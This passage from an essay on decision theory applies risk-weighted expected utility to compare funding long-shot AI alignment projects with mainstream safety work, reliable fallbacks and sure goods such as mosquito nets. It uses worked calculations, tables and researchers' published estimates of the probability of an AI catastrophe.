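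If the chance of disaster is only one in five, averting a disaster improves one of the worst outcomes, which a risk-averse person cares about a great deal. But if disaster is nearly certain, a future in which the moonshot works is among the best 6% of outcomes, and she gives those little weight.

The multiplier is 1 where ksᵏ⁻¹ = 1, so the break-even point is

s = (1/k)^(1/(k − 1)).

The break-even point is 0.5 for k = 2 and 0.44 for k = 1.5. As k approaches 1, it falls towards 0.37 but never below it. So if a funder with a power function puts the chance of a good outcome below 37%, her risk aversion gives her no extra reason to fund a small moonshot, whether it is mild or strong.

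Every convex risk function has a break-even point of some kind. The function rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 1, so its average slope is 1, and unless it is a straight line, its slope must be below 1 at the start and above 1 at the end. The location of the break-even point can vary a lot. For example, a function made of two straight lines that meet at r(0.05) = 0.01 has a slope of 0.2 before that point and 1.04 after it, so a funder with this function breaks even at s = 0.05. Someone with k = 1.54 gives the same answer to the question about saving 10 or 1,000 people but breaks even at 0.45.

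### Insurance for optimists, a lottery ticket for pessimists

Buchak's distinction between existential insurance and existential lottery tickets makes these figures less strange. Existential insurance lowers the probability of an already unlikely but massively bad event, as a campaign against nuclear weapons might. An existential lottery ticket raises the probability of an unlikely but massively good event, and her example is SpaceX's plan to colonise Mars. She compares both with a steady programme, such as handing out mosquito nets, which does a modest amount of good almost regardless of what else happens.

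In Buchak's example, the bad event has a utility of −100, the good one 100 and the ordinary course of events 0. The insurance moves 0.01 of probability from the bad event to the ordinary course, and the lottery ticket moves 0.01 from the ordinary course to the good event. The steady programme improves the ordinary course just enough to raise expected value by 1, as the other two do. Anyone with a strictly convex r prefers the insurance to the steady programme and the steady programme to the lottery ticket. Buchak leaves the probabilities of the extreme events open. If each is 0.1 and k is 2, the insurance raises REU by 1.81, the steady programme by 1.00 and the lottery ticket by 0.21.

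An alignment moonshot can be either kind. It is insurance at m = 0.8, where disaster is unlikely, and a lottery ticket at m = 0.05, where survival is unlikely. It counts as insurance in Buchak's sense only if catastrophe is improbable to begin with, though its backers may describe it as protection against catastrophe in both cases.

The multiplier compares the moonshot with a sure gain, a benefit that people receive in every state. Saving lives this year comes close, since those people will enjoy at least some extra years even if disaster follows. A benefit that exists only if the world survives, such as better institutions in 2080, is uncertain, so REU discounts it too. With a power function, REU multiplies its expected value by mᵏ⁻¹. A small moonshot of equal expected value is therefore worth k times as much as such a benefit, whatever m is. A pessimist with k = 2 should value the moonshot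 at about a tenth of a sure gain of equal expected value, but at twice a benefit of equal expected value that depends on the world surviving.

### More risk aversion does not always help

Even if some risk aversion favours a moonshot, more risk aversion may not favour it more strongly. The next table gives the multiplier for q = 0.01 at several values of k.

| m | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
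|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.46 | 1.90 | 4.08 | 7.58 |
| 0.8 | 1.34 | 1.60 | 2.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.32 | under 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.04 | under 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.11 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

At m = 0.8 the multiplier rises to a peak of about 2.06 near k = 4.5, then drops below 1 at about k = 12. In the formula ksᵏ⁻¹, raising k increases the first factor proportionally but shrinks the second exponentially, and the shrinking eventually outweighs the increase. The peak lies at k = −1/ln s, which is less than 1 when s is below 0.37. For a pessimist with s in that range, any increase in risk aversion makes the moonshot look worse.

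When k is high, nearly all the weight falls on the worst futures, at the very end of the line. At m = 0.8 the moonshot leaves 198 disasters in place, and with k = 20 those 198 futures carry 98.8% of the weight, so the funder gives little weight to the two disasters the moonshot averts. As k increases without limit, the rule approaches maximin, which gives the moonshot no value.

This result depends on the moonshot having some chance of failure. If q were 1, the moonshot would rule out disaster, and the multiplier would be (1 − mᵏ)/(1 − m), which is above 1 for every m and k and grows with k.

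Economists have known since the 1980s that a more risk-averse person may rationally spend less on preventing a loss. The usual explanation is that she pays for prevention in advance, so if the loss happens anyway, she is worse off than if she hadn't paid. The two-outcome model ignores that cost, so the effect here has another cause. Even so, one result is that willingness to pay to prevent a small loss rises with risk aversion if the probability of loss is below one half, which is also the break-even point for k = 2.

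Very high values of k are implausible for a reasonable person. The answers about saving 10 or 1,000 people gave values between 1.3 and 2. When k is below 2 and s is above about 0.61, more risk aversion raises the multiplier. The reversal at high k is mainly a reason not to argue for long shots by appealing to extreme caution.

### Where a moonshot is worth most

The multiplier leaves out the size of the expected gain, which is larger for pessimists. For small q, multiplying the expected gain of (1 − m)q by kmᵏ⁻¹ gives the total gain in REU:

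kmᵏ⁻¹(1 − m)q.

The factor mᵏ⁻¹ rises with m and the factor 1 − m falls, so the product has a peak somewhere in between. Its derivative with respect to m is zero where (k − 1)(1 − m) = m, and hence at

m = (k − 1)/k.

The peak is at m = 1/3 for k = 1.5, m = 1/2 for k = 2, and m = 0.8 for k = 5. Under expected value, the peak is at m = 0, where mainstream methods are certain to fail and every success of the moonshot changes the outcome.

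With k = 2 the total is 2m(1 − m)q, which is symmetric around m = 1/2. A funder who is 95% sure mainstream methods will suffice therefore values the moonshot at about 0.1q, almost the same as a funder who is 95% sure they will fail. A risk-neutral pessimist would value it 19 times as highly as a risk-neutral optimist. At m = 0 the approximation breaks down and the exact gain is r(q). With q = 0.01 that is 0.0001, a hundredth of the expected gain.

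All these figures hold q fixed. If q is lower where m is lower, the pessimist's value falls further.

### The same test under weighted-linear utility

REU might produce this pattern only because it weights outcomes by rank. Under weighted-linear utility (WLU), disaster keeps its extra weight however common it is. Let the good outcome have weight 1 and disaster weight b, with b above 1 for a risk-averse person. Then

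WLU = s / [s + b(1 − s)],

and a small increase in s has a multiplier of

b / [s + b(1 − s)]².

With b = 4 and q = 0.01, the exact multipliers are 1.57 at m = 0.8, 0.42 at m = 0.3 and 0.27 at m = 0.05. The break-even value of m is √b/(1 + √b), which is two thirds for b = 4 and never below one half. WLU is therefore harder to satisfy than REU in this respect. For a funder with m = 0.45, REU with a mild k can give a multiplier just above 1, but WLU cannot do so with any b above 1.

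This is because WLU is a weighted average that gives disaster a large weight. When disaster is already likely, it dominates the average, so a slightly higher chance of survival barely changes the result. Greater risk aversion also has the same double effect as under REU. At m = 0.8, the multiplier peaks at b = 4 and falls to 0.23 by b = 100.

WLU reduces the moonshot's value to pessimists less than REU does. As m approaches zero, the WLU multiplier approaches 1/b, so with b = 4 the moonshot keeps at least a quarter of its expected value, whereas REU with k = 2 removes almost all of it. The total gain under WLU peaks at m = (b − 2)/(b − 1), or two thirds for b = 4, but the peak is shallow, with a gain of 0.33q there and 0.26q at m = 0.05. If b is 2 or less, the total gain is largest at m = 0, as it is for expected utility. Under both rules, risk aversion lowers the moonshot's value for a pessimist.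 Under REU, a sufficiently extreme pessimist should also care less than an optimist about the same moonshot, but under WLU this requires fairly strong risk aversion.

### How likely people think disaster is

REU uses the total probability of a good outcome, however it comes about. Governments might halt development, for example, or superhuman AI might never arrive. One minus a person's estimate of the probability of an AI disaster is therefore a better guide to her multiplier than her opinion of mainstream methods alone, and the calculations below use that figure in place of m.

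The newest large survey of AI researchers, the fourth in a series AI Impacts began in 2016, collected answers in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median researcher saw a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, puts the lower quartile at 1% and takes the spread as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything.

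AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, and about 10% answered. People at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in those venues. The exact wording of the question seems to matter little. AI Impacts assigns versions of it at random, and in 2023 all three had medians of 5% or 10%, according to its *FAQ*.

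Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the median for such a catastrophe from any cause was 15%. This definition leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die and includes catastrophes from which humanity could recover, so the figures are only a rough guide to s.

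Some well-known researchers give a similar number for a much shorter period. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* adds that he was speaking for himself and that he thinks researchers do not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. His m for superintelligence may well be lower than 0.9, because his estimate must also allow for the possibility that nobody builds it within ten years. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thought 10% within a decade was a reasonable estimate but said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

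Others think disaster is more likely than not. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction or a comparable loss of control is before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered between 60% and 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, while other respondents called the risk low or said there was too little knowledge to estimate it. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes partly to who chose to attend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that everyone will die if anybody builds superhuman AI with present methods. Their view makes m nearly zero, but their s could be higher because they also campaign for governments to prevent anyone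 from building it.

At the other end, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that recent successes do not show that AI can sustain its own improvement without people, and he calls confident predictions of imminent extinction irresponsible. He gives no probability. Someone who agrees with him and puts the risk near zero gets the highest multiplier available, close to k, but has almost no expected gain to multiply.

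The table below shows what these estimates imply for a moonshot with q = 0.01 and a funder with k = 2. The last row illustrates near-certainty.

| Estimate | Chance of disaster | Gain in expected utility | Risk multiplier | Gain in REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, lower quartile | 1% | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0.0002 |
| AI researchers, median | 10% | 0.0010 | 1.8 | 0.0018 |
| AI researchers, upper quartile | 25% | 0.0025 | 1.5 | 0.0038 |
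| Harvard audience, mean (rounded) | 50% | 0.0050 | 1.0 | 0.0050 |
| Chalmers professors, lowest answer | 60% | 0.0060 | 0.8 | 0.0048 |
| Chalmers professors, highest answer | 80% | 0.0080 | 0.4 | 0.0033 |
| Near-certain pessimist | 95% | 0.0095 | 0.1 | 0.0010 |

A funder who defers to the mean response in the AI Impacts survey has an s of about 0.82 and a multiplier of 1.6. Most of the researchers in that survey gave estimates at which risk aversion helps.

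### The pessimist's difficulty

REU therefore gives the least support to the people who are surest that mainstream methods will fail. With k = 2, someone who is 95% sure of disaster has to divide the moonshot's value by nine. This is awkward for such people, who have the most reason to look for alternatives and may be inclined to argue for them on grounds of caution.

She can reply that her expected-value case is strong enough without risk aversion, since at 95% the expected gain is 0.0095, more than nine times the median researcher's. This is a good reply if she is risk-neutral. If she is risk-averse, REU replaces expected utility, so she has to work out how much of that gain remains after the discount.

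A moderately risk-averse agent will usually still place a high value on a small chance of averting disaster. With k = 2, a funder who puts the chance of disaster at 80% values the moonshot at 0.0033, nearly twice as much as the median researcher would. Her valuation falls below the median researcher's only when her estimate passes 90%, or 99% with k = 1.5. Even at 95% with k = 2, the moonshot is worth as much as saving about 8 million lives for certain. Buchak cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that mosquito nets prevent a death for between $2,676 and $7,458. At $5,000 a death, a $10 million grant for nets would save 2,000 people. If the same grant funded a moonshot with a q of 0.01, the ninefold discount for risk aversion would not come close to changing the choice. The funder would prefer the nets only if q were below about 3 in a million.

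The reply fails if risk aversion is strong. With k = 5, the same moonshot at 95% is worth only about 3,500 certain lives, so a slightly lower q would make the nets the better choice. Anyone with k = 5 who puts the chance of disaster above about a third also values the moonshot less than the median researcher with the same k would. So a pessimist who argues that the stakes call for extreme caution weakens her own case for the moonshot.

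She might replace the convex risk function with the common S-shaped one, which, as Buchak notes, would favour existential lotteries. One example is r(x) = 2x − 3x² + 2x³. Its slope is about 1.7 at both 0.05 and 0.95, and 0.5 in the middle, so a pessimist with this function gets as much extra support as an optimist does. That may describe how people feel about a last hope, but the argument no longer rests on risk aversion, because this person is attracted to long shots at low probabilities.

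Thinking collectively also helps the pessimist, because REU gives the least weight to the first improvements on near-certain disaster. If all moonshots together could raise the chance of a good outcome from 0.05 to 0.5, the whole effort would have a multiplier of 0.55 with k = 2, five times that of a single project with q = 0.01. Buchak leaves open whether a donor should consider what her own money can do or what everyone's money can do together. A risk-averse pessimist has more reason than most to take the collective view, but only if other funders will contribute on that scale.

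A harder problem for REU is that bad news can lower the value of a moonshot. Suppose a funder thinks there is an even chance that nobody will build superhuman AI, in which case all will be well, and only a 0.1 chance that mainstream methods will suffice if somebody does. Her total probability of a good outcome is 0.55. With k = 2 and q = 0.01, the moonshot has an expected gain of 0.0045 and an REU gain of 0.0050. Then she learns that superhuman AI is certainly coming. The expected gain doubles to 0.0090, because the moonshot is now certain to be relevant, but the REU gain falls to 0.0019. Under REU, she should now value the moonshot less than half as much as before, although the project is unchanged and she has just learned that the danger it addresses is real. A defender of REU can say that survival now depends on luck, and that a cautious person gives little weight to good outcomes that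 depend on luck. Many people will find it more natural to conclude that the project has become more urgent.

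## How moonshots compare with mainstream work and with reliable fallbacks

The risk multiplier compares a moonshot with a sure gain, but a funder usually has other AI projects to choose from. Some make mainstream methods more likely to suffice, some make the world better if those methods do suffice, and some make failure less bad. Risk aversion affects each comparison differently. The examples below use r(x) = x² unless otherwise noted.

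### Mainstream work that leads to the same good outcome

Suppose a mainstream project would raise m from 0.8 to 0.803, while a moonshot with q = 0.01 would raise the total probability of a good outcome from 0.8 to 0.802. Both projects turn disasters into the same good outcome. The mainstream project adds 0.0048 to REU and the moonshot adds 0.0032. The mainstream project's gain is about 1.5 times as large, as it is under expected utility.

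Changing the degree of risk aversion would not change this order. With two outcomes, REU is B + r(s)(G − B), so if r always increases, the option with the larger s has the higher REU. Weighted-linear utility gives the same order because its value also rises with s. Under both rules, a moonshot therefore beats a mainstream project that raises m by d exactly when (1 − m)q is greater than d, a condition that depends on m but not on k. In the example, q would have to exceed 0.015. Maximin ranks the two projects equally because disaster remains possible with either.

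If the mainstream project averts three disasters in a thousand futures and the moonshot averts two, a cautious funder has reason to prefer the mainstream project, even if the moonshot is designed for the hard worlds she fears, because her aim is to avoid disaster. The moonshot's backers may be right that the mainstream gain is illusory because a single cause will defeat all the mainstream safeguards at once. But that is a claim about probabilities, and an appeal to caution cannot establish it.

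The proof assumes that a rescued hard world is as good as one in which mainstream methods sufficed. Philip Trammell's essay gave a reason to doubt this, but dropping the assumption makes little difference. If m is 0.8, q is 0.02 and a rescued world has a utility of only 0.5, the moonshot has an expected gain of 0.002, the same as a mainstream project that raises m to 0.802. The REU gains are 0.003208 for the moonshot and 0.003204 for the mainstream project. REU gives the two gains almost the same weight because both projects add good outcomes at almost the same place in the ranking, just below the worlds that would have gone well anyway.

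### Work that improves worlds already going well

The ranking can change if the rival project makes good worlds better. Suppose mainstream methods have a 70% chance of sufficing, and the world has a utility of 80 if they do and 0 if they don't. Project M raises the 80 to 82, perhaps by making well-behaved AI systems more useful in medicine. Project X is a moonshot that, if mainstream methods fail, has a 5% chance of raising the utility from 0 to 80.

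| | Expected utility | Gain | REU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 0.7 × 80 = 56 | | 0.49 × 80 = 39.20 | |
| Project M | 0.7 × 82 = 57.4 | 1.4 | 0.49 × 82 = 40.18 | 0.98 |
| Project X | 0.715 × 80 = 57.2 | 1.2 | 0.715² × 80 = 40.90 | 1.70 |

A risk-neutral funder chooses project M, while a funder with k = 2 chooses project X. Even slight risk aversion (any k above about 1.16) reverses the order. Under expected utility, X needs a success rate of at least 5.8% in hard worlds to match M, compared with only 2.9% when k = 2.

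The same shift occurs for every convex risk function. If a project raises the value of the good outcome by δ, it adds sδ to expected utility and r(s)δ to REU, so its multiplier is r(s)/s. On a graph of r, this is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point at s, and therefore the average slope of the curve between 0 and s. A small moonshot has a multiplier of r′(s), the slope of the curve at s itself. A convex curve never gets flatter from left to right, so its slope at the end of a stretch is at least as great as its average slope over that stretch:

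r′(s) ≥ r(s)/s.

The two sides are equal only if r is a straight line from 0 to s. For a large moonshot, comparing the average slope between m and s with the average slope between 0 and m gives the same result. If r is a power function, the two multipliers differ by a factor of k, as they did in the previous section for benefits that depend on survival.

This argument makes no assumption about how likely disaster is, so it applies to pessimists as well as optimists. At m = 0.2, project X's multiplier is 0.44 and project M's is 0.2. Both compare badly with a sure gain, but risk aversion still raises X relative to M. Weighted-linear utility has a similar effect. If disaster has weight b and good outcomes have weight 1, a small moonshot's multiplier is b/[s + b(1 − s)] times project M's. This ratio is 2.1 when b = 4 and s = 0.7. If the weight falls as outcomes improve, M does even worse.

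Convexity matters, however, because with the S-shaped function 2x − 3x² + 2x³, the inequality holds only when s is at least 0.75. At s = 0.7, this function favours project M.

Much mainstream work both reduces the risk of disaster and improves the worlds where disaster is avoided. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully may lower the chance of disaster and also make the model a better product. At s = 0.7 and k = 2, the multiplier is about 1.4 for the reduction in risk and 0.7 for the improvement in good worlds. A risk-averse funder comparing such a project with a moonshot should therefore estimate how much of the project's expected benefit comes from preventing disaster, and discount the rest.

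### A fallback that works reliably

A fallback leaves the probability of disaster unchanged and makes the disaster less bad. Let disaster have a utility of 0 and the good outcome a utility of 1, and suppose that the fallback raises the 0 to a small amount δ in every hard world that nothing else rescues. The expected gain is (1 − s)δ. REU rises from r(s) to δ + r(s)(1 − δ), a gain of (1 − r(s))δ. Hence

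risk multiplier = (1 − r(s)) / (1 − s).

A convex r that runs from 0 to 1 never rises above the diagonal, so r(s) is at most s and the multiplier is never below 1. With k = 2 it equals 1 + s. On the graph of r, it is the slope of the line from the point at s to the top right-hand corner, and so the average slope over the rest of the curve. That makes it at least as large as r′(s). For k = 2 the multipliers are:

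| Probability of a good outcome (s) | Improving good worlds | Very small moonshot | Reliable fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.05 |

A moonshot adds almost as much value as a fallback for an optimist, but much less for a pessimist. A fallback that raises the value of disaster from 0 to 0.01 has the same expected gain as a moonshot with q = 0.01. At m = 0.8, the fallback adds 0.0036 to REU and the moonshot adds 0.0032. At m = 0.05, the fallback adds 0.0100 and the moonshot adds 0.0010. When the expected benefits are equal, a risk-averse funder who is nearly certain of disaster should therefore look for ways to make it less bad before looking for a small chance of escaping it.

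Greater risk aversion always strengthens the case for a reliable fallback. At s = 0.8 and k = 20, the fallback's multiplier is 4.9, whereas the moonshot's has fallen to 0.30. Under maximin, the moonshot has no value, but the fallback is worth its full δ because it improves the worst outcome.

All this depends on reliability. Suppose that the fallback works only in a fraction t of hard worlds. For k = 2 its multiplier is then

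2s + (1 − s)t.

The same formula applies to a moonshot, with t in place of q, and it does not include the size of the improvement. A moonshot has the same multiplier as a fallback that works in 1% of hard worlds and restores everything when it works. At s = 0.3, a fallback has to work in more than 57% of hard worlds for its multiplier to exceed 1. This threshold rises to 75% at s = 0.2 and to 95% at s = 0.05. If s is at least one half, any chance of success is enough.

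Fire insurance is therefore a fair comparison for a reliable fallback, however likely the funder thinks disaster is. It is a fair comparison for a long shot only if disaster is improbable. A long shot is like a policy that pays out in only one of every hundred fires but pays a hundred times as much per dollar of premium. For a homeowner with a 1% chance of fire and k = 2, that policy's multiplier is 1.98, compared with 1.99 for an ordinary policy, as long as the payment does not exceed the loss. With a 95% chance of fire, the multiplier would be 0.11 for the long-shot policy and 1.05 for the ordinary one.

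Few projects in alignment are reliable fallbacks. The *Plan B* agenda of keeping a misaligned AI free of spiteful goals has the form of one, but it relies on shaping an AI's goals in exactly those worlds where developers have failed to shape them as they intended. If it worked in a tenth of hard worlds, its multiplier at s = 0.3 would be 0.67, hardly better than a moonshot's. The calculation treats extinction as the worst outcome, and it changes if some failures are worse.

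### Self-insurance and self-protection

Economists have studied the same contrast since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-insurance, which shrinks a loss, as a sprinkler system does, from self-protection, which makes the loss less likely, as a burglar alarm does. A fallback is self-insurance and a moonshot is self-protection. Ehrlich and Becker suspected that the incentive for self-protection might depend little on attitudes to risk. They reasoned, in a passage quoted in *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024), that money spent on prevention lowers a person's income equally in every state and doesn't change the size of the loss. Insurance, by contrast, moves income from good states to bad ones.

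*Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984 working paper, published as a journal note in 1985) proves that, under expected utility, more risk-averse people always spend more on self-insurance but may spend more or less on self-protection. When we scale two people's utilities so that they agree on how bad the loss is, the more risk-averse person minds losing an extra dollar more than the other does if the loss has occurred, and less if it has not. She pays for self-protection in both cases, so the probability of the loss determines whether she minds the cost more than the other person does.

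Bruno Jullien and colleagues found the corresponding threshold in 1999: the more risk-averse person spends more on prevention if and only if the probability of loss is low enough. Peter warns that the threshold is hard to test because it depends on both people's preferences. McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1991), in *Paying to Improve Your Chances*, had described it as the line between gambling and insurance. A lightning rod counts as insurance because it makes an unlikely fire less likely. An aspiring fashion model who pays for a lavish portfolio is gambling, because it somewhat raises her chance of an unlikely success. They also proved that if a less risk-averse person chooses to remove the risk entirely, a more risk-averse person will too. The same exception applies to the moonshot, since its multiplier always exceeds 1 when q = 1.

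In these theorems, risk aversion comes from the shape of the utility function, which has no effect in a choice between two fixed outcomes. They therefore support the results for REU only by analogy. In 1993, Konrad and Skaperdas studied rank-dependent rules, the family that includes REU, and proved that self-insurance still increases with risk aversion. For self-protection, they used Menahem Yaari's dual theory, which is REU with utility proportional to money. According to Peter, they found that risk aversion can again either increase or decrease self-protection, depending on whether the probability of loss is below or above a threshold.

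Both results follow from the REU formula. A person with wealth w who spends e and may lose L has an REU of w − e − L + r(s)L, where s is the probability of no loss. If spending slightly more raises s slightly, the benefit is proportional to r′(s), which rises with risk aversion when s is high and falls when s is low. If the spending reduces L instead, each dollar of reduction is worth 1 − r(s), which rises with risk aversion at every s.

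Peter gives an example in which someone with 200 has a 65% chance of losing 100 and can spend 30 to reduce that chance to 35%. The spending leaves expected wealth at 135. It also lowers the worst outcome from 100 to 70. For comparison, suppose that the same 30 could instead reduce the loss from 100 to about 54, which also leaves expected wealth unchanged. With utility proportional to money, the net gains in REU are:

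| k | Making the loss less likely | Making the loss smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 3 | −6.8 | 14.2 |

A mildly risk-averse person pays to make the loss less likely, but a strongly risk-averse person does not. Both pay to make the loss smaller, and the more risk-averse they are, the more they gain from doing so.

Self-insurance has less of an advantage when it can fail. *Reliability of Risk Management* (Briys, Schlesinger and Graf v.d. Schulenburg, 1991) gives an example in which a person with wealth of 4 has a 20% chance of losing 2 and can spend money to reduce the loss. If the measure always works, she spends more the more risk-averse she is. If it has a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of doing nothing, her spending first rises with risk aversion and then falls, because her worst case is now the full loss plus the wasted money. For example, a sprinkler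 that doesn't work may burn in the fire and add to the damage.

Briys and colleagues admit that spending declines only at levels of risk aversion that seem rather high empirically. The same qualification holds under REU. At s = 0.8, the multiplier for a fallback that works in 90% of hard worlds stays above 1 until k reaches about 85, while the moonshot's drops below 1 at a k of about 12. An imperfect fallback can therefore still count as insurance for any reasonable funder who thinks disaster fairly unlikely.

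Ehrlich and Becker also found that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, but that market insurance and self-protection can be complements, for instance when an insurer charges less to customers who take precautions. Courbage (2001) found that these results also hold under the dual theory. Nobody sells insurance against an AI catastrophe, so the mechanism that makes them complements is missing. A fallback reduces how much a moonshot can save. If the fallback raises the value of disaster from 0 to 0.01, it lowers the moonshot's value by 1%, which is no reason to avoid funding both.

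### Sure small goods against unlikely large ones

In Buchak's comparison of existential insurance, a steady programme and a lottery ticket, risk-averse donors favour the insurance and risk-inclined donors favour the lottery ticket. Neither group favours the steady programme, even though it is certain to do some good. This result depends on all three options being available. A pessimist choosing only between a moonshot and mosquito nets has no insurance option, and if the two have equal expected value, risk aversion leads her to choose the nets.

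The result can also fail at extreme levels of risk aversion, where a small gain in every state can beat the insurance, as it does under maximin. If the bad event in Buchak's example has a probability of 0.1 and the insurance reduces that to 0.09, the preference switches at a k of about 37, far above the values that people's ordinary choices suggest.

A more common reason to prefer sure goods is ambiguity aversion, which matters here because nobody knows q. Buchak uses a rule called α-maximin, under which a chooser calculates an option's expected utility for every probability she takes seriously, then gives weight α to the highest result and 1 − α to the lowest. She is ambiguity-averse if α is below 0.5. An ambiguity-averse chooser prefers a steady programme to both the insurance and the lottery ticket if those two have uncertain effects on the probabilities and all three options are equally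 good on average.

Applying the same averaging to REU combines risk aversion with ambiguity aversion. Suppose that m is 0.8 and that q could be anything from 0 to 0.02. At the midpoint, the moonshot has an expected gain of 0.002. A funder with k = 2 and no ambiguity aversion values it at about 0.0032, and a risk-neutral funder with α = 0.25 values it at 0.001. A funder with both k = 2 and α = 0.25 values it at about 0.0016, so she prefers a sure gain of 0.002. She would choose the moonshot only if her α were above about 0.31. Moderate ambiguity aversion can therefore cancel the advantage that an optimist's risk aversion gives the project.

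Ambiguity aversion counts against a project whose own chances of success are unclear, but it can favour research that is most valuable if alignment is hard. Suppose a funder is considering two plausible theories of how hard alignment is and cannot say how likely either is. On the optimistic theory, m is 0.9, a mainstream grant adds 0.004 to the probability of a good outcome, and a moonshot grant adds nothing. On the pessimistic theory, m is 0.5, the moonshot grant adds 0.004, and the mainstream grant adds nothing. With α = 0.25 and no risk aversion, the moonshot grant is worth 0.003 and the mainstream grant 0.001, because the moonshot helps on the theory that gives the lower expected utility.

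### Dividing money between programmes

Buchak argues that risk-averse donors have a reason to divide their money that expected-utility maximisers lack. In her example, a donor has $200 for two charities, and each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity is effective and 1 if it isn't. If each charity has an even chance of being effective, every division has an expected value of 3. With k = 2, giving everything to one charity has an REU of 2 + 2 × 0.5² = 2.5. If the charities' chances are independent, giving $100 to each has an REU of 2 + 0.75² + 0.25² = 2.625. If exactly one of them is effective, dividing the money guarantees 3. A risk-averse donor may therefore divide the money even if one charity is slightly worse in expectation.

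Dividing money helps a risk-averse donor by narrowing the spread of outcomes around the same average. In the two-outcome model, this argument does not apply to mainstream work and moonshots, although they look ideal for it because a moonshot matters only when mainstream methods fail. When the only possible outcomes are good and bad, two options with the same average have the same probabilities, and therefore the same spread. The best division is whichever gives the largest s, and it is the same for every k.

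A funder may have good reason to support both. A second grant for the same moonshot may achieve less than a first grant for a mainstream project. This is the argument from neglect, and it applies equally to a risk-neutral funder. Ambiguity aversion can also favor supporting both. If the two theories in the last example agreed on m, either grant alone would be worth 0.001 at α = 0.25, but half of each would add 0.002 under both theories.

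Buchak lists exceptions to her argument, which arise because the world is risky before anyone donates. One is a charity that protects against an existing danger. If one charity's vitamins work against a disease that may be present and another's only benefit people who are already healthy, a risk-averse donor should give everything to the first. Projects M and X fit this pattern. Splitting the money equally between them raises REU by 1.33, while giving it all to X raises it by 1.70. Another exception, which she takes from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, arises when the world's value is already so uncertain that the donation with the higher expected value stochastically dominates a mixture.

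Her argument applies much better to fallbacks. Suppose that m is 0.3 and that mainstream methods can fail in two equally likely ways, each of which needs its own fallback. The first grant to a fallback raises the outcome of that kind of failure from 0 to 0.02, and a second raises it to 0.04. Two grants have an expected gain of 0.014 however the funder divides them. If both go to the same fallback, the REU gain is 0.0133, because the other kind of failure is as bad as before. If each fallback gets one grant, the REU gain is 0.0182, because the outcome improves whichever way mainstream methods fail.

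A risk-averse donor's best choice also depends on what other people fund. In Buchak's last exception, other donors are already giving at least $200 more to one charity than to the other, so a risk-averse donor should give everything to the neglected one to hedge the donors' combined bet. Similarly, if other funders have already paid for one of the two fallbacks, the donor should put both of her grants into the other.

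## When the worst outcome is worse than extinction

The two-outcome model treats disaster as the worst outcome. Some futures could be worse than extinction, such as one in which billions of people live in constant pain. If such futures are possible, survival is a gamble that a risk-averse person may have reason to refuse. Pettigrew uses this possibility to object to longtermism, the view that securing a long and good future is the most urgent priority. Longtermists usually argue that preventing extinction has more expected value than anything else a donor could fund. Pettigrew accepts their account of value and changes only the decision rule.

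### Four futures

In his model, a donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund reduces the risk of extinction and tries to improve future lives. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. A donation to the Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and a donation to the Foundation raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures rise or fall to compensate, each in proportion to its original value.

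One unit of utility is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. In the long happy future, ten billion people live like this for a billion years, which gives 10¹⁹ units. The long miserable future has the same number of people for the same length of time, but is worth −10¹⁹ units. The mediocre future covers everything in between. In the extinction scenario, humanity ends within a century. The table shows Pettigrew's figures if the donor does nothing, and the weights that REU gives each future when k = 1.5.

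| Future | Utility | Probability | Probability × utility | Weight at k = 1.5 | Weight × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 100 trillion | 3.2 in 100 million | 0.3 trillion |
| Mediocre | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | 0.1 trillion | about 0.985 | 0.1 trillion |
| Extinction | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | 100 | about 0.015 | 150 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −1 trillion | 1.5 in 10 million | −1.5 trillion |
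| Total | | | about 99 trillion | | about −1.1 trillion |

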